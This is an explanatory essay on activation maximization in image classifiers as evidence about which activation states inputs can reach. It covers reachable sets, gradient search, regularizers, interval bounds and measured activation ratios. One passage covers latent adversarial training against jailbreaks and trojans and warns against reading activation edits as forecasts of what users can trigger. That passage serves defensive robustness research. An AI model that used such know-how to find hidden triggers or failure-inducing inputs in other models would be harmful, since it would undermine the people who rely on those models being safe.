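# Activation maximization in vision models as evidence about which neuron states inputs can reach

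## Neuron activations and the states inputs can produce

Activation maximization searches for an input, usually an image, that makes the activation of one chosen part of a neural network as high as possible. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced it in 2009. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares it to a 1950s experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat pictures on a screen, recorded from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for bars of light at certain angles. Most people use the technique to learn what a part of a network detects, but the images it yields are also evidence about which internal states someone can produce in a network by choosing its input alone.

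### Units, layers and activation states

A neural network performs many simple arithmetic operations in sequence. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook on proving properties of networks, describes it as a graph of nodes, each of which takes in numbers, performs one operation and passes on one number. In its first example, one node computes 2x + 1 and passes the result to a second node, which computes max(0, x). The second node leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An input of 3 gives 7 at both nodes, and an input of −2 gives −3 at the first and 0 at the second. The operation max(0, x) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is very common in modern networks. Training sets the constants (here, 2 and 1), which then stay fixed.

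Nodes are usually arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its input. A *unit*, or neuron, is one number computed inside the network, and its *activation* is the value it takes on a given input. Nguyen and colleagues write the activation as a(θ, x), where θ is the trained parameters and x is the image. With θ fixed, only x can change the activation. The network and the set of allowed inputs therefore determine which values a unit can take, even if nobody knows what those values are.

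Counting is a little more complicated in image networks because a convolutional layer applies the same small operation to every patch of the picture, so one neuron produces a whole grid of values. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Shan Carter and colleagues, 2019) examines InceptionV1, an image classifier in which each neuron produces hundreds of values per picture. A researcher can study the value at a single position or the whole grid, called a *channel*. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) mostly uses channels. The word "unit" can refer to either, provided that one number, such as the average over the grid, represents the channel.

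The *activation state* of a layer is the list of all its activations on one input. With two units, the state is a point on a plane, and with several hundred units, it is a point in a space with several hundred axes. *Feature Visualization* calls this space "activation space" and defines it as all possible combinations of neuron activations. "Possible" here covers any list of numbers of the right length, whether or not an image exists that produces it.

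### Natural states, reachable states and the whole space

Much of the confusion about which states inputs can produce inside a network comes from failing to distinguish three sets of points, each containing the one before.

- The *natural states* are those that a stated sample of ordinary data produces. For a single unit, the span of activations over such a sample is its *natural range*.
- The *reachable set* holds every state that some permitted input produces, ordinary or not.
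- *Activation space* holds every point, including those that no input produces.

Let f be the part of the network up to the chosen layer, D the sample, X the set of permitted inputs, and n the number of units in that layer. Then f(D) ⊆ f(X) ⊆ ℝⁿ.

The natural states we observe depend on which images are sampled. Carter and colleagues ran one million photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled image collection, through InceptionV1 and kept the activations at one position in each. They caution that the resulting map shows only activations within the distribution of that sample. Nguyen and colleagues note that the space of images is so large that a dataset may lack the ones that would activate a given unit.

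The concept of a reachable set comes from a different field, research on verifying safety-critical systems. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) defines the problem as determining whether a network, given a fixed set of input vectors, can compute any vector in a given set of output vectors. This definition concerns the network's final output, but it applies unchanged to a hidden layer, whose activations are the output of the network cut short at that layer.

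An input that produces a given state is a *preimage* of that state. The map from inputs to states is *surjective* if every point in the state space has a preimage. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, note that the maps between a network's layers are typically not surjective, so some internal states have no real input that produces them. In networks with ReLU units, one reason is that no input can make max(0, x) negative. The more interesting unreachable states are among the positive values, and even a network small enough to work out by hand has them.

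### A layer with two units

Let the input be a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), each between 0 and 1, as if an image had two pixels. The layer has two units:

A = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

B = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the two pixels in natural data always have the same value, between 0.2 and 0.6. Then A ranges from 0.4 to 1.2, and B is always 0. Someone with only this data would think A was a modestly active unit and B was a dead one.

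A method from *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) helps find every state the permitted inputs can produce. It splits the inputs by which units receive positive numbers and which receive negative ones, computes the states for each pattern, and takes the union. Here x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the inputs need to be split only by the sign of x₁ − x₂.

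When x₁ is smaller than x₂, B is 0 and A can take any value between 0 and 2. These states form a line along the bottom of the plane.

Where x₁ is at least as large as x₂, both ReLUs leave their numbers alone: A = x₁ + x₂ and B = x₁ − x₂. Solving for the pixels gives

x₁ = (A + B)/2 and x₂ = (A − B)/2.

The first pixel is at most 1, so A + B is at most 2. The second pixel is at least 0, so B is at most A. B also cannot be negative, so these states fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). The line from the other case lies on the triangle's bottom edge, so the triangle is the whole reachable set.

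| Input (x₁, x₂) | A | B | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0 | lowest A in natural data |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | 0 | highest A in natural data |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | highest A for any permitted input |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | highest B for any permitted input |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 1.5 | 0.3 | permitted, outside the natural data |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | not permitted: x₁ exceeds 1 |

Taken one at a time, the units look very controllable. Inputs can raise A from its natural maximum of 1.2 to 2, and they can wake up B, which natural data never does. The two separate ranges, 0 to 2 and 0 to 1, suggest a rectangle of area 2. The triangle has area 1. Half of the rectangle is out of reach, including the corner (2, 1) where both units are at their maximum. The only pixel values that would produce that corner are 1.5 and 0.5, and the first is brighter than a pixel can be. (Allow pixels up to 1.5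 and the corner becomes reachable, which is why any claim about reachability has to say which inputs are permitted.)

The units also constrain each other away from the corner. When A is at 1.5, B can be at most 0.5, and when A is at its maximum of 2, B must be 0. The reachable share of the box spanned by the units' separate ranges can shrink quickly as a layer grows. With ten copies of this pair, each with its own two pixels, the reachable set fills 1/1024 of the box for the twenty units. Real layers are not made of independent pairs, so this fraction is not an estimate for them, but the example shows that the ranges of single units may reveal little about which joint states are reachable.

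The verification textbook has a more extreme example, in which two ReLU units take the same number x, between 0 and 1, as input. Their outputs are always equal, so the reachable set is the diagonal of a square, which has no area. Interval arithmetic, a quick method that tracks a lower and an upper bound for each node separately, returns the whole square. This error is harmless when proving safety, because a network that behaves well on the whole square also behaves well on the diagonal. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to know which states inputs can produce, because the square includes states that no input produces.

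The reachable set is hard to compute exactly. The number of sign patterns doubles with every added unit, and the textbook describes exact verification as typically an NP-complete problem (one with no known fast general method) that is hard to scale to large networks. Interval arithmetic instead gives an outer boundary, which may be far too wide. A search over inputs, such as activation maximization, approximates the set from inside, because each input it finds proves that one state is reachable. A failed search proves very little, because a better search might have succeeded.

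### Controlling the input and editing the activations

The difference between the triangle and the rectangle matters because some people can do more than feed a network inputs. Anyone with a copy of the network can also stop the computation partway, overwrite the activations and run the later layers on the new values. In the two-unit network, they can set the activations to (2, 1) directly. A chatbot user who types into a text box can only produce states in the reachable set.

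Suppose a later layer of the two-unit network malfunctions whenever B exceeds 0.5. Natural data would never expose the fault, but the input (1, 0) triggers it, and an attacker with access only to the pixels could find that input. Now suppose the malfunction occurs when A + B exceeds 2.5 instead. Someone editing activations could easily find this fault, and it would look the same to them as the first one, but no permitted input can trigger it because A + B never exceeds 2 on the triangle.

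Developers still have good reasons to search for failures by editing activations. Casper and colleagues studied failures that developers don't anticipate, such as jailbreaks and trojans (hidden triggers planted during training). Ordinary adversarial training looks for inputs that cause failures and trains the model on them, which is slow when the input space is enormous. Their method, latent adversarial training, perturbs a hidden layer instead. They did not expect real attackers to have access to that layer, but they expected that a failure that is hard to provoke through the input might be easier to provoke there. They also saw an advantage in using states that no input can produce, because a search that doesn't have to find a real input can cover failures that an input search would miss. In tests on image classification, text classification and text generation, the method usually improved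 both robustness to unfamiliar attacks and performance on clean data, compared with adversarial training on inputs.

To keep the edits from straying into an irrelevant part of the space, they clipped the perturbed activations to the minimum and maximum found in the current batch of data. These limits bound each unit separately, so they can allow combinations of values that no input produces. In the two-unit network, a batch of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0) produces the three corners of the triangle, but the minimum and maximum of each unit define the full rectangle, so clipping leaves an edit to (2, 1) unchanged. This may not matter much for training, since robustness on unreachable states does no obvious harm. It matters a good deal for anyone who treats the edit as a forecast of what users can do, and Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) warn against that reading for language models in *Steered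 LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) raises a related question about natural states. Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations, and the paper asks whether a successful steering vector recreates an activation that the model naturally uses. The answer could be no even if some strange prompt would produce exactly that activation. In the two-unit network, for example, an input can produce the state (1.5, 0.3) even though the natural data never does.

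### The argument from optimized images

If optimized images activate units far more strongly than anything in natural data, one might infer that inputs can produce a very wide range of states in networks generally, and that prompts can probably also produce the states found by editing a language model. This inference needs four premises, which serve here to sort the evidence and are not the position of any one author.

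1. Optimized inputs drive single units beyond their natural range.
2. Natural data therefore underestimate what inputs can reach.
3. Reach over single units indicates reach over whole activation states.
4. What holds for images and vision networks carries over to prompts and language models.

The premise about natural range can be tested by comparing the activations found by the search with those from a large sample of ordinary images. The conclusion that ordinary images underestimate the reachable range almost follows from that premise, but it also assumes that the optimized images are permitted inputs. *Feature Visualization* describes images from an unrestricted search as full of high-frequency patterns that activate neurons in ways that "don't occur in real life". An attacker who can submit any file of pixels can still use such images. If the network only receives input from a camera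 pointed at ordinary scenes, they may be unavailable, which would make the relevant reachable set smaller.

The inference from units to states has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that inputs can reach more states than natural data show. This is true of the two-unit network, where the states from natural data form a short line and the states that inputs can reach form a triangle. The strong version is that inputs can reach more or less any combination of values that the units can take separately, and the two-unit network is a counterexample to it. The conclusion about editing depends on something close to the strong version, because an edit sets a whole state and not just the value of one unit. Carter and colleagues observe that networks rarely use neurons in isolation, which is a reason to expect that real layers also have constraints among their units.

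Activation maximization is harder in language models because words, unlike pixels, cannot change by tiny amounts. Casper and colleagues point out that tokenization, which cuts text into the word fragments a language model reads, is not differentiable, so the gradient methods that find optimized images do not apply directly to text. Discrete inputs also change which states are reachable. Varying the pixels of the two-unit network can produce every state in a solid triangle, but prompts of limited length can produce only finitely many separate states, because there are only finitely many such prompts.

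## How activation maximization finds an image

A simple way to learn what a unit responds to is to look through a dataset for the images that activate it most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, argued that nobody has to stop at the dataset. With the parameters fixed, the activation is a function a(x) of the image alone, so one can search all images for

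x* = argmax a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here argmax means the x for which a(x) is largest, ‖x‖ is the length of the image treated as a vector, and ρ is a length chosen in advance. The limit on length is needed because a first-layer unit, before its nonlinearity, is a weighted sum of the pixels. If some pattern makes that sum positive, multiplying every pixel by ten makes it about ten times larger, so without the limit there would be no maximum.

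### One run

The standard search is gradient ascent:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a/∂xₜ

The gradient ∂a/∂x gives how fast the activation rises as each pixel gets brighter, and ε sets the size of the step. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass. Training uses gradients to change the parameters, whereas activation maximization keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image.

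A run usually begins with noise. Erhan and colleagues drew each pixel at random between 0 and 1. A forward pass gives the activation of the chosen unit, and a backward pass gives the gradient. For CaffeNet, an image classifier that takes color pictures of 227 × 227 pixels, the gradient has about 155,000 entries. The search adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image and then brings the image back into the permitted set. Erhan and colleagues did this by rescaling it to the average length of the images in their dataset. A search for valid pictures would instead clip each pixel, changing values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Then the cycle repeats. Erhan and colleagues stopped when the activation had nearly ceased to rise, but later work often fixes the number of steps. *Feature Visualization* uses 2,560, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use 1,000 in *Representation Understanding via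 Activation Maximization*.

The two-pixel network from the previous section is small enough to follow by hand. Its second unit is B = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Whenever x₁ is larger than x₂, the gradient is (1, −1): brighten the first pixel and darken the second. With a step size of 0.2, a search from (0.5, 0.4) goes like this:

| Step | Pixels before clipping | Pixels after clipping | B |
|---|---|---|---|
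| 0 | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 |
| 3 | (1.1, −0.2) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | (1.2, −0.2) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The search has found the true maximum. If it had started from (0.3, 0.6), the image would never have changed. At that point x₁ − x₂ is negative, so B is 0 and stays 0 if either pixel changes slightly, which makes the gradient (0, 0). Erhan and colleagues avoided this problem for the target unit by maximizing the sum that enters the nonlinearity, in this case x₁ − x₂, which has a gradient that is nonzero everywhere. In a deep network, however, the ReLUs of earlier layers can still make the gradient zero.

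### Why an unrestricted search produces noise

Erhan and colleagues worked with small networks trained on 28 × 28 pictures of digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural images, and many of their results looked like recognizable parts of images. On larger classifiers, the same procedure mostly produces static. Nguyen and colleagues show an image produced this way for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output, which the network classifies as a bell pepper although a person sees no pepper in it. Such images are full of high frequencies, meaning that brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next.

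Part of the cause is how convolutional networks shrink an image. If a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls inside two of its windows, and the pixels between fall inside only one. On the backward pass, the pixels covered twice collect gradient from both windows, so the gradient has a checkerboard pattern that comes from the layout of the network rather than from what the neuron responds to. Each further layer of this kind adds its own checkerboard, as does each pooling layer (which summarizes a small neighborhood by one number). *Feature Visualization* calls this an important part of the explanation but says its authors did not fully understand the rest.

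Zhu and Cangelosi point to networks' sensitivity to faint, high-frequency changes, the property behind adversarial examples (images altered slightly so that a network misreads them). Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, so training on them leaves the network's response to pixel-level static largely untested. The update rule also changes each pixel according to its own entry in the gradient. Nothing in the rule makes neighboring pixels change together, and a smooth, pepper-shaped change would require thousands of them to do so.

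### What each kind of regularizer rules out

Most of the research since 2009 has gone into making the images legible. The oldest family of methods subtracts a penalty R(x) from the objective, so the search maximizes a(x) − R(x). According to Nguyen and colleagues, Simonyan and colleagues penalized pixels of extreme intensity, and others penalized total variation, the summed differences between neighboring pixels. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), by Yosinski and colleagues, combined several such regularizers, including a slight blur of the image at every step. These methods disfavor harsh or jagged images, but they also weaken real edges, which are high-frequency too. Some later work therefore replaced the blur with a bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas and leaves edges alone.

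A penalty can change which image the search selects. Suppose one image has an activation of 60 and a penalty of 30, and another has an activation of 40 and a penalty of 5. Subtracting the penalties gives scores of 30 and 35, so the search selects the second image, although the first activates the unit much more strongly.

Before each step, the *Feature Visualization* procedure randomly shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Static that depends on an exact alignment with the network's grid loses its effect when the image moves by a pixel, so the search has to find patterns that excite the unit under all these small changes. An image that strongly excites the unit only at one precise alignment is still a valid input, but this search will tend to miss it.

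*Feature Visualization* also moved the search out of pixel space. Any picture is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall), and a Fourier transform converts pixels to waves and back. The authors ran gradient ascent on the waves, after scaling them so that all frequencies carried equal energy. Because every picture can be described in waves, this excludes no image and leaves the maxima where they were, but it changes the direction of the steepest step and therefore which maximum the search moves toward. The authors could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer.

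On recent architectures, searching over waves alone still produced too much high-frequency energy. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) averaged the spectra of images made this way for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, and found far more high-frequency energy than in ImageNet photographs. Their method, MACO, sets the magnitude of every wave to its average over natural images and searches only over the phases. They chose phase because experiments show that people recognize objects mainly by it. MACO's images also carry over better to other networks. VGG16, a separate classifier, assigned the intended class to 90 percent of the MACO images made on a network called ResNetV2, against 20 percent for the earlier Fourier method. However, hardly any photograph has exactly average magnitudes,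 so MACO excludes nearly all natural images along with the static.

A network trained to draw natural images can replace hand-written rules about what they look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a short code h into a realistic picture, and ran gradient ascent on the code to maximize the activation a(G(h)). They also kept each number in the code within three standard deviations of what real images give. The search can then reach only images that the generator can draw. Fel and colleagues object that nobody can tell which parts of such a picture reflect the network under study and which reflect the generator. This is a serious problem for finding out what a unit detects, but it hardly matters for reachability, because the image produces the activation regardless of how it was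 made.

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, have since replaced earlier generators. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts the text prompt of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, until the picture strongly activates the chosen units of a classifier. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that prompts can only steer toward what words can describe, and instead add the gradient of the activation directly to each denoising step. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) maximizes features inside diffusion models themselves by searching over the compressed latent images they operate on.

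Zhou and colleagues also offer a reason why optimized images can look strange even under a good regularizer. Maximizing a(x) − λR(x) finds the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)), and in high dimensions the most probable point can be very different from a typical sample. For example, a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time gives about 600 heads in 1,000 throws, yet the most probable sequence is 1,000 heads. They therefore draw samples from a distribution instead of looking for its peak. In their comparison, human raters gave the sampled images 2.92 out of 4 for interpretability and gave MACO's images 1.92.

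*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximization with matching the activations that real images produce. For each channel in a few layers, it sorts the activations from the generated image and those from real reference images, then adjusts the generated image to shrink the difference between the two lists. Sorting discards position, so the object can be anywhere in the picture. But a channel with many more strong activations than it has on real images increases the difference, which discourages the repeated eyes and peppers of older methods. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, correctly named the class of 67 percent of the images VITAL made for the network ResNet50, and 13 percent of MACO's. For correctly classified real photographs, the figure was 69 percent.

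The methods that make the best pictures are poorly suited to finding how strongly inputs can activate a unit. VITAL is designed to match the activation statistics of real images. Zhou and colleagues tuned every method in their comparison to the activation level of the top ImageNet photographs, which makes the comparison of legibility fair but doesn't test how high the unit's activation can go. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues chose their settings by how the results looked, and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its image was. A researcher studying which activations inputs can reach would want few restrictions beyond the set of permitted inputs, and would accept static in the images.

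### Why a found image is a proof and a failed search is not

Let M be the highest activation that any permitted input can produce in a unit. If a search returns a permitted image x̂, then

M ≥ a(x̂).

A badly tuned optimizer, an odd regularizer or a restricted search can weaken the bound but can't make it false, because one forward pass on the final image measures the activation it produces. The bound must use this activation without the regularizer's penalty. In the example above, the winning image shows that the unit can reach 40, even though the search scored it at 35.

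The reverse inference fails because a(x) is generally non-convex. It can have many separate peaks and flat stretches, and gradient ascent only climbs from its starting point. Erhan and colleagues expected this to cause trouble, so they tested each unit from nine random starts. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern and to similar activations. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or these units had something close to a single peak. Such agreement is decent evidence that a search has found the main peak reachable from random noise, but it can't rule out a higher peak that can't be reached that way.

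*Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (2017) reports the true maxima for a small digit classifier with three hidden layers of eight ReLU units each. The authors rewrote the network as a set of linear constraints, with each pixel between 0 and 1 and a binary variable for whether each ReLU is on or off. An exact solver then found a provably best input for each unit within a second. Their preliminary gradient-based search did much worse and many times could not find any meaningful input with an activation above zero, as one would expect from flat regions like the one at (0.3, 0.6). Someone with only the gradient search might have concluded that no input could activate these units.

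Searches on large networks also tend to stop before they converge. *Feature Visualization* reports that results seemed to keep improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so progress had slowed but not ended. The activations from such runs are probably below the true maximum, by an unknown amount.

### Upper bounds from interval arithmetic

Showing that a unit cannot exceed some value requires covering every permitted input at once. Interval arithmetic, the quick outer boundary from the previous section, does this layer by layer. For a unit that computes a weighted sum, the upper bound uses the highest possible value of every input with a positive weight and the lowest possible value of every input with a negative weight. The lower bound does the opposite. The method then applies ReLU to both bounds.

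In the two-pixel network, for example, x₁ − x₂ ranges from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1, and ReLU turns [−1, 1] into [0, 1] for B. The same method gives [0, 2] for A. Both intervals match the exact ranges worked out earlier.

Now add a second layer that again computes the sum and the difference, A + B and A − B, each followed by a ReLU. Interval arithmetic gives A + B an upper bound of 2 + 1 = 3. The true maximum is 2, because the bound assumes that A is 2 and B is 1 at the same moment, the corner of the rectangle that no permitted input reaches. The third layer inherits this mistake and makes a new one. If every further layer repeats the same sum and difference, the first unit in each behaves as follows:

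| Layer | Interval upper bound | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 21 | 8 |

The ratio of the bound to the true value fluctuates from layer to layer but grows without limit. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves more generally that interval bounds grow exponentially with depth relative to the best possible bounds, even when the layers only rotate their input. It attributes this to the wrapping effect, in which the method encloses the reachable states at each layer in a box, then computes the next layer's bounds as if every point in the box were reachable.

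The method is appealing because it needs little computation. Bounding all layers takes about as much as four ordinary evaluations of the network, according to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022). Tighter methods need more. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes one that solves a separate optimization problem to bound a unit, so it can account for dependencies such as the one between A and B. Computing the tightest possible box is intractable for ReLU networks in general, according to *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023). Verification researchers still compete on speed and scale every year, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues summarize the most recent contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

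The true maximum lies between the lower and upper bounds. For the first unit of layer 4, a search that found the input (1, 0) would show that the unit can reach 4, and interval arithmetic would show that it cannot exceed 8. These two results would not settle whether it can reach 6. In the digit classifier, the exact solver found the true maximum, but that network has only 24 hidden units. For a large image classifier, the upper bound from plain interval arithmetic may be too loose to be useful, which leaves the images found by search as the main evidence.

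### When an optimized image counts

A lower bound holds only for inputs the network could receive, and optimizers routinely produce images outside that set. Erhan and colleagues mention in a footnote that they did not keep pixel values within the range of the training data. Restricting the values to between 0 and 1 had given worse results, and they saw no need for it because they wanted a picture of what a unit computes. Their activations therefore do not show how strongly a valid picture can activate a unit. In the hand-worked run, a search without clipping would have reached B = 1.3 at step 3, above the true maximum of 1. MACO's constraint does not guarantee valid pixels on its own, because if the phases line up so that all the waves peak at the same point, that point can be far brighter than white.

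Saving an optimized image can change it, because ordinary image files store each color value as one of 256 whole numbers, while the optimizer works with fractions. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a paper on adversarial examples, Carlini and Wagner optimize without this restriction, round each value to the nearest whole number, and count an attack as successful only if it still works. If rounding damages the result, they repair it by changing one pixel at a time. They found that rounding rarely mattered for one standard attack that changed pixels by 10 percent, but did matter for their own attacks, which made much smaller changes. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) reviewed 35 attack methods, tested 20 tools, and reported that the conversion can make an attack fail.

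Saving the optimized image in 8-bit format rounds each value between 0 and 1 by at most 1/510, so the activation changes by at most about 1/510 times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. With CaffeNet's 155,000 inputs and an average absolute gradient of, say, 0.01, that worst case is about 3. In practice, rounding errors are randomly positive or negative and their effects mostly cancel, so the usual loss should be much smaller. The actual loss can be measured by saving the image, loading it again and recomputing the activation.

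Loading the image again also tests the preprocessing. A photograph is normally resized, cropped and color-rescaled before it reaches the first layer, and many searches optimize the array that comes out of those steps. Some real image file must produce that array when it passes through the normal pipeline. This problem is harder when the search optimizes a latent. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, the search finds a latent that raises the activation, then decodes it into a picture for the analyst. Encoding that picture might not return the same latent, so the picture itself may not produce the activation.

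Finally, researchers have to use the same measure of activation for the optimized image and for natural images. A ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero, so the values before and after it can differ, and a channel's average over its grid can be far below its value at the most active position. If a researcher reports the peak for the optimized image and the average for the photographs, the optimized image can seem to exceed the natural range even when it does not.

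## How far optimized images exceed the natural range

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether optimized images help people predict what a network responds to. Optimized images helped, but strongly activating photographs helped more. Participants chose correctly 92 percent of the time after seeing photographs and 82 percent after seeing optimized images. The experiment needed both kinds of image for the same channels, and an appendix compares how strongly each kind activated them. This comparison directly tests the first premise.

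### A tenfold difference in InceptionV1

Borowski and colleagues studied 45 channels of InceptionV1, trained on ImageNet. The channels came from all nine of the network's Inception modules (blocks that apply several filter sizes in parallel), from the early mixed3a to the last, mixed5b. They chose 36 by drawing one at random from each of the four branches in every module, and picked the other nine by hand because they looked easy to interpret. They measured a channel's activation as the average over its whole grid, before the ReLU.

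They ranked the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set by this average and kept the top 200 for each channel as the natural images. They then made ten optimized images per channel using the *Feature Visualization* procedure with its published settings, adding a term that pushes the ten to differ from one another. The activations of the optimized images were "almost always about one magnitude larger" than those of the natural images, or roughly ten times as high.

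They also searched for images that minimize a channel's activation and compared them with the photographs that activated it least. Before the ReLU, optimized images can push a channel below its natural range as well as above it, but going below matters less because the ReLU removes the difference.

The tenfold figure is a rough and probably low estimate of how far inputs can push activations beyond the natural range. The random shifts and rotations in the search rule out some strong images, and the extra term for variety lowers activation somewhat. The comparison also uses the average of the ten optimized images instead of the best one. It uses the average of the top 200 photographs too, which makes the ratio somewhat too high. This effect is probably small, since the 200 activations were so close together that their standard deviations are too small to see in the appendix figure.

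### The best of 1.4 million photographs

Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, used a much larger natural sample and a weaker search. They were evaluating a method for experiments on living neurons, where nobody can compute a gradient, so the search uses only the activation that each image produces. It starts with 20 images from an image generator, then uses a genetic algorithm to derive the next 20 from those that produced higher activations. Over 500 rounds, it tests 10,000 images. The natural sample was 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs, including the ones used to train CaffeNet, the first network they tested.

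One of their examples is the CaffeNet output unit for "goldfish":

| Images tried | Highest activation |
|---|---|
| 10,000 random photographs | 30.67 |
| All 1,431,167 photographs | 40.55 |
| 10,000 images made by the search | 72.42 |

The optimized image activated the unit 1.8 times as strongly as the best photograph, which was indeed a picture of a goldfish.

Xiao and Kreiman repeated the comparison for 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks. In 26 of the 28 layers, the optimized images activated the units significantly more strongly than the best photographs in the whole collection. This held even for a network trained on pictures of places, although the generator had been trained on ImageNet. When they restarted the search from ten other sets of random images, the final activations varied by less than 10 percent (one standard deviation).

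The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where the search did not clearly beat even the best of 10,000 random photographs. A failed search is weak evidence that stronger activations are unreachable, because the generator may be bad at producing what these units respond to. But the natural maximum may also be close to the true maximum in these layers. An early unit responds to only a small patch of the image, and 1.4 million photographs contain an enormous number of small patches. A gradient search on the same units would help distinguish these explanations.

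### Why one ratio is near ten and the other near two

Sample size explains only a small part of the difference. Xiao and Kreiman found that the highest activation in a random sample grows almost logarithmically with the number of photographs, so every tenfold increase in the sample adds a similar amount. For the goldfish unit, going from 10,000 photographs to all 1.43 million raised the maximum by 9.88, or about 4.6 per factor of ten. At that rate, a sample of 50,000, the number Borowski and colleagues used, would have a maximum near 34, and the ratio would be 2.1 instead of 1.8.

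The same line reaches 72.42 at about 13 trillion photographs. This extrapolation is rough because it uses only two points from a single unit, but it suggests that collecting more photographs is an impractical way to find a unit's maximum.

The variety of photographs in the comparison sample matters as well as their number. When Xiao and Kreiman drew the same number of photographs from only 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the maxima in late layers were significantly lower. A narrow sample therefore makes any optimized image look more extreme.

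The way each study reduces a unit to one number probably matters more. The goldfish unit has a single value per image, but a channel has a grid of values. A photograph usually contains a given pattern in one or two places, whereas an optimized image can repeat it everywhere. In a channel with only four positions, for example, the best photograph might produce the values 10, −4, −3 and −1 before the ReLU, while the optimized image produces 10 at all four.

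| Measure of the channel | Photograph | Optimized image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before the ReLU | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Average after the ReLU | 2.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Highest single position | 10 | 10 | 1 |

In this example, no position exceeds the photograph's highest value, yet the average before the ReLU is 20 times as high. Negative values pull the photograph's average toward zero, and dividing by a number near zero can make the ratio arbitrarily large. Borowski and colleagues used the average before the ReLU, so their result shows that inputs can push a channel's average far beyond its natural range, but not that any one position reaches ten times its natural maximum. The goldfish unit is better evidence on that narrower question because it has no grid to average over.

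The ratio also depends on how the search is restricted. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), Wang and Ponce maximized the activation of the same units in convolutional networks with two image generators. BigGAN draws photorealistic objects, while DeePSim, the type of generator Xiao and Kreiman used, mostly draws textures that don't look like photographs. DeePSim reached higher activations in every layer they tested, even the final layer, whose units stand for kinds of objects, whether the search used gradients or an evolutionary algorithm. Requiring an image to look like a photograph therefore lowers the activation a search can reach. Since the search for the goldfish unit used no gradients and stopped after 10,000 images, a less restricted search would probably have exceeded 72.42.

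Some of the excess may come from contrast, since raising a pattern's contrast can make it activate a unit more strongly. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization at natural activation levels, the images had much less color contrast than ordinary optimized images. Measuring the ratio at equal contrast would better show the unit's preference for unusual patterns. But a high-contrast image is still a permitted input, so the activation it produces counts as reachable.

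### Vision transformers

There is less evidence for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. Zhu and Cangelosi ran activation maximization on one, ViT-B/16. Because a transformer has no convolutional channels, they took one entry of the vector that the network keeps for each patch and combined its values over all patches. A ratio of these combined values would have the same problem as an average over a grid, because an optimized image can put the preferred pattern in every patch.

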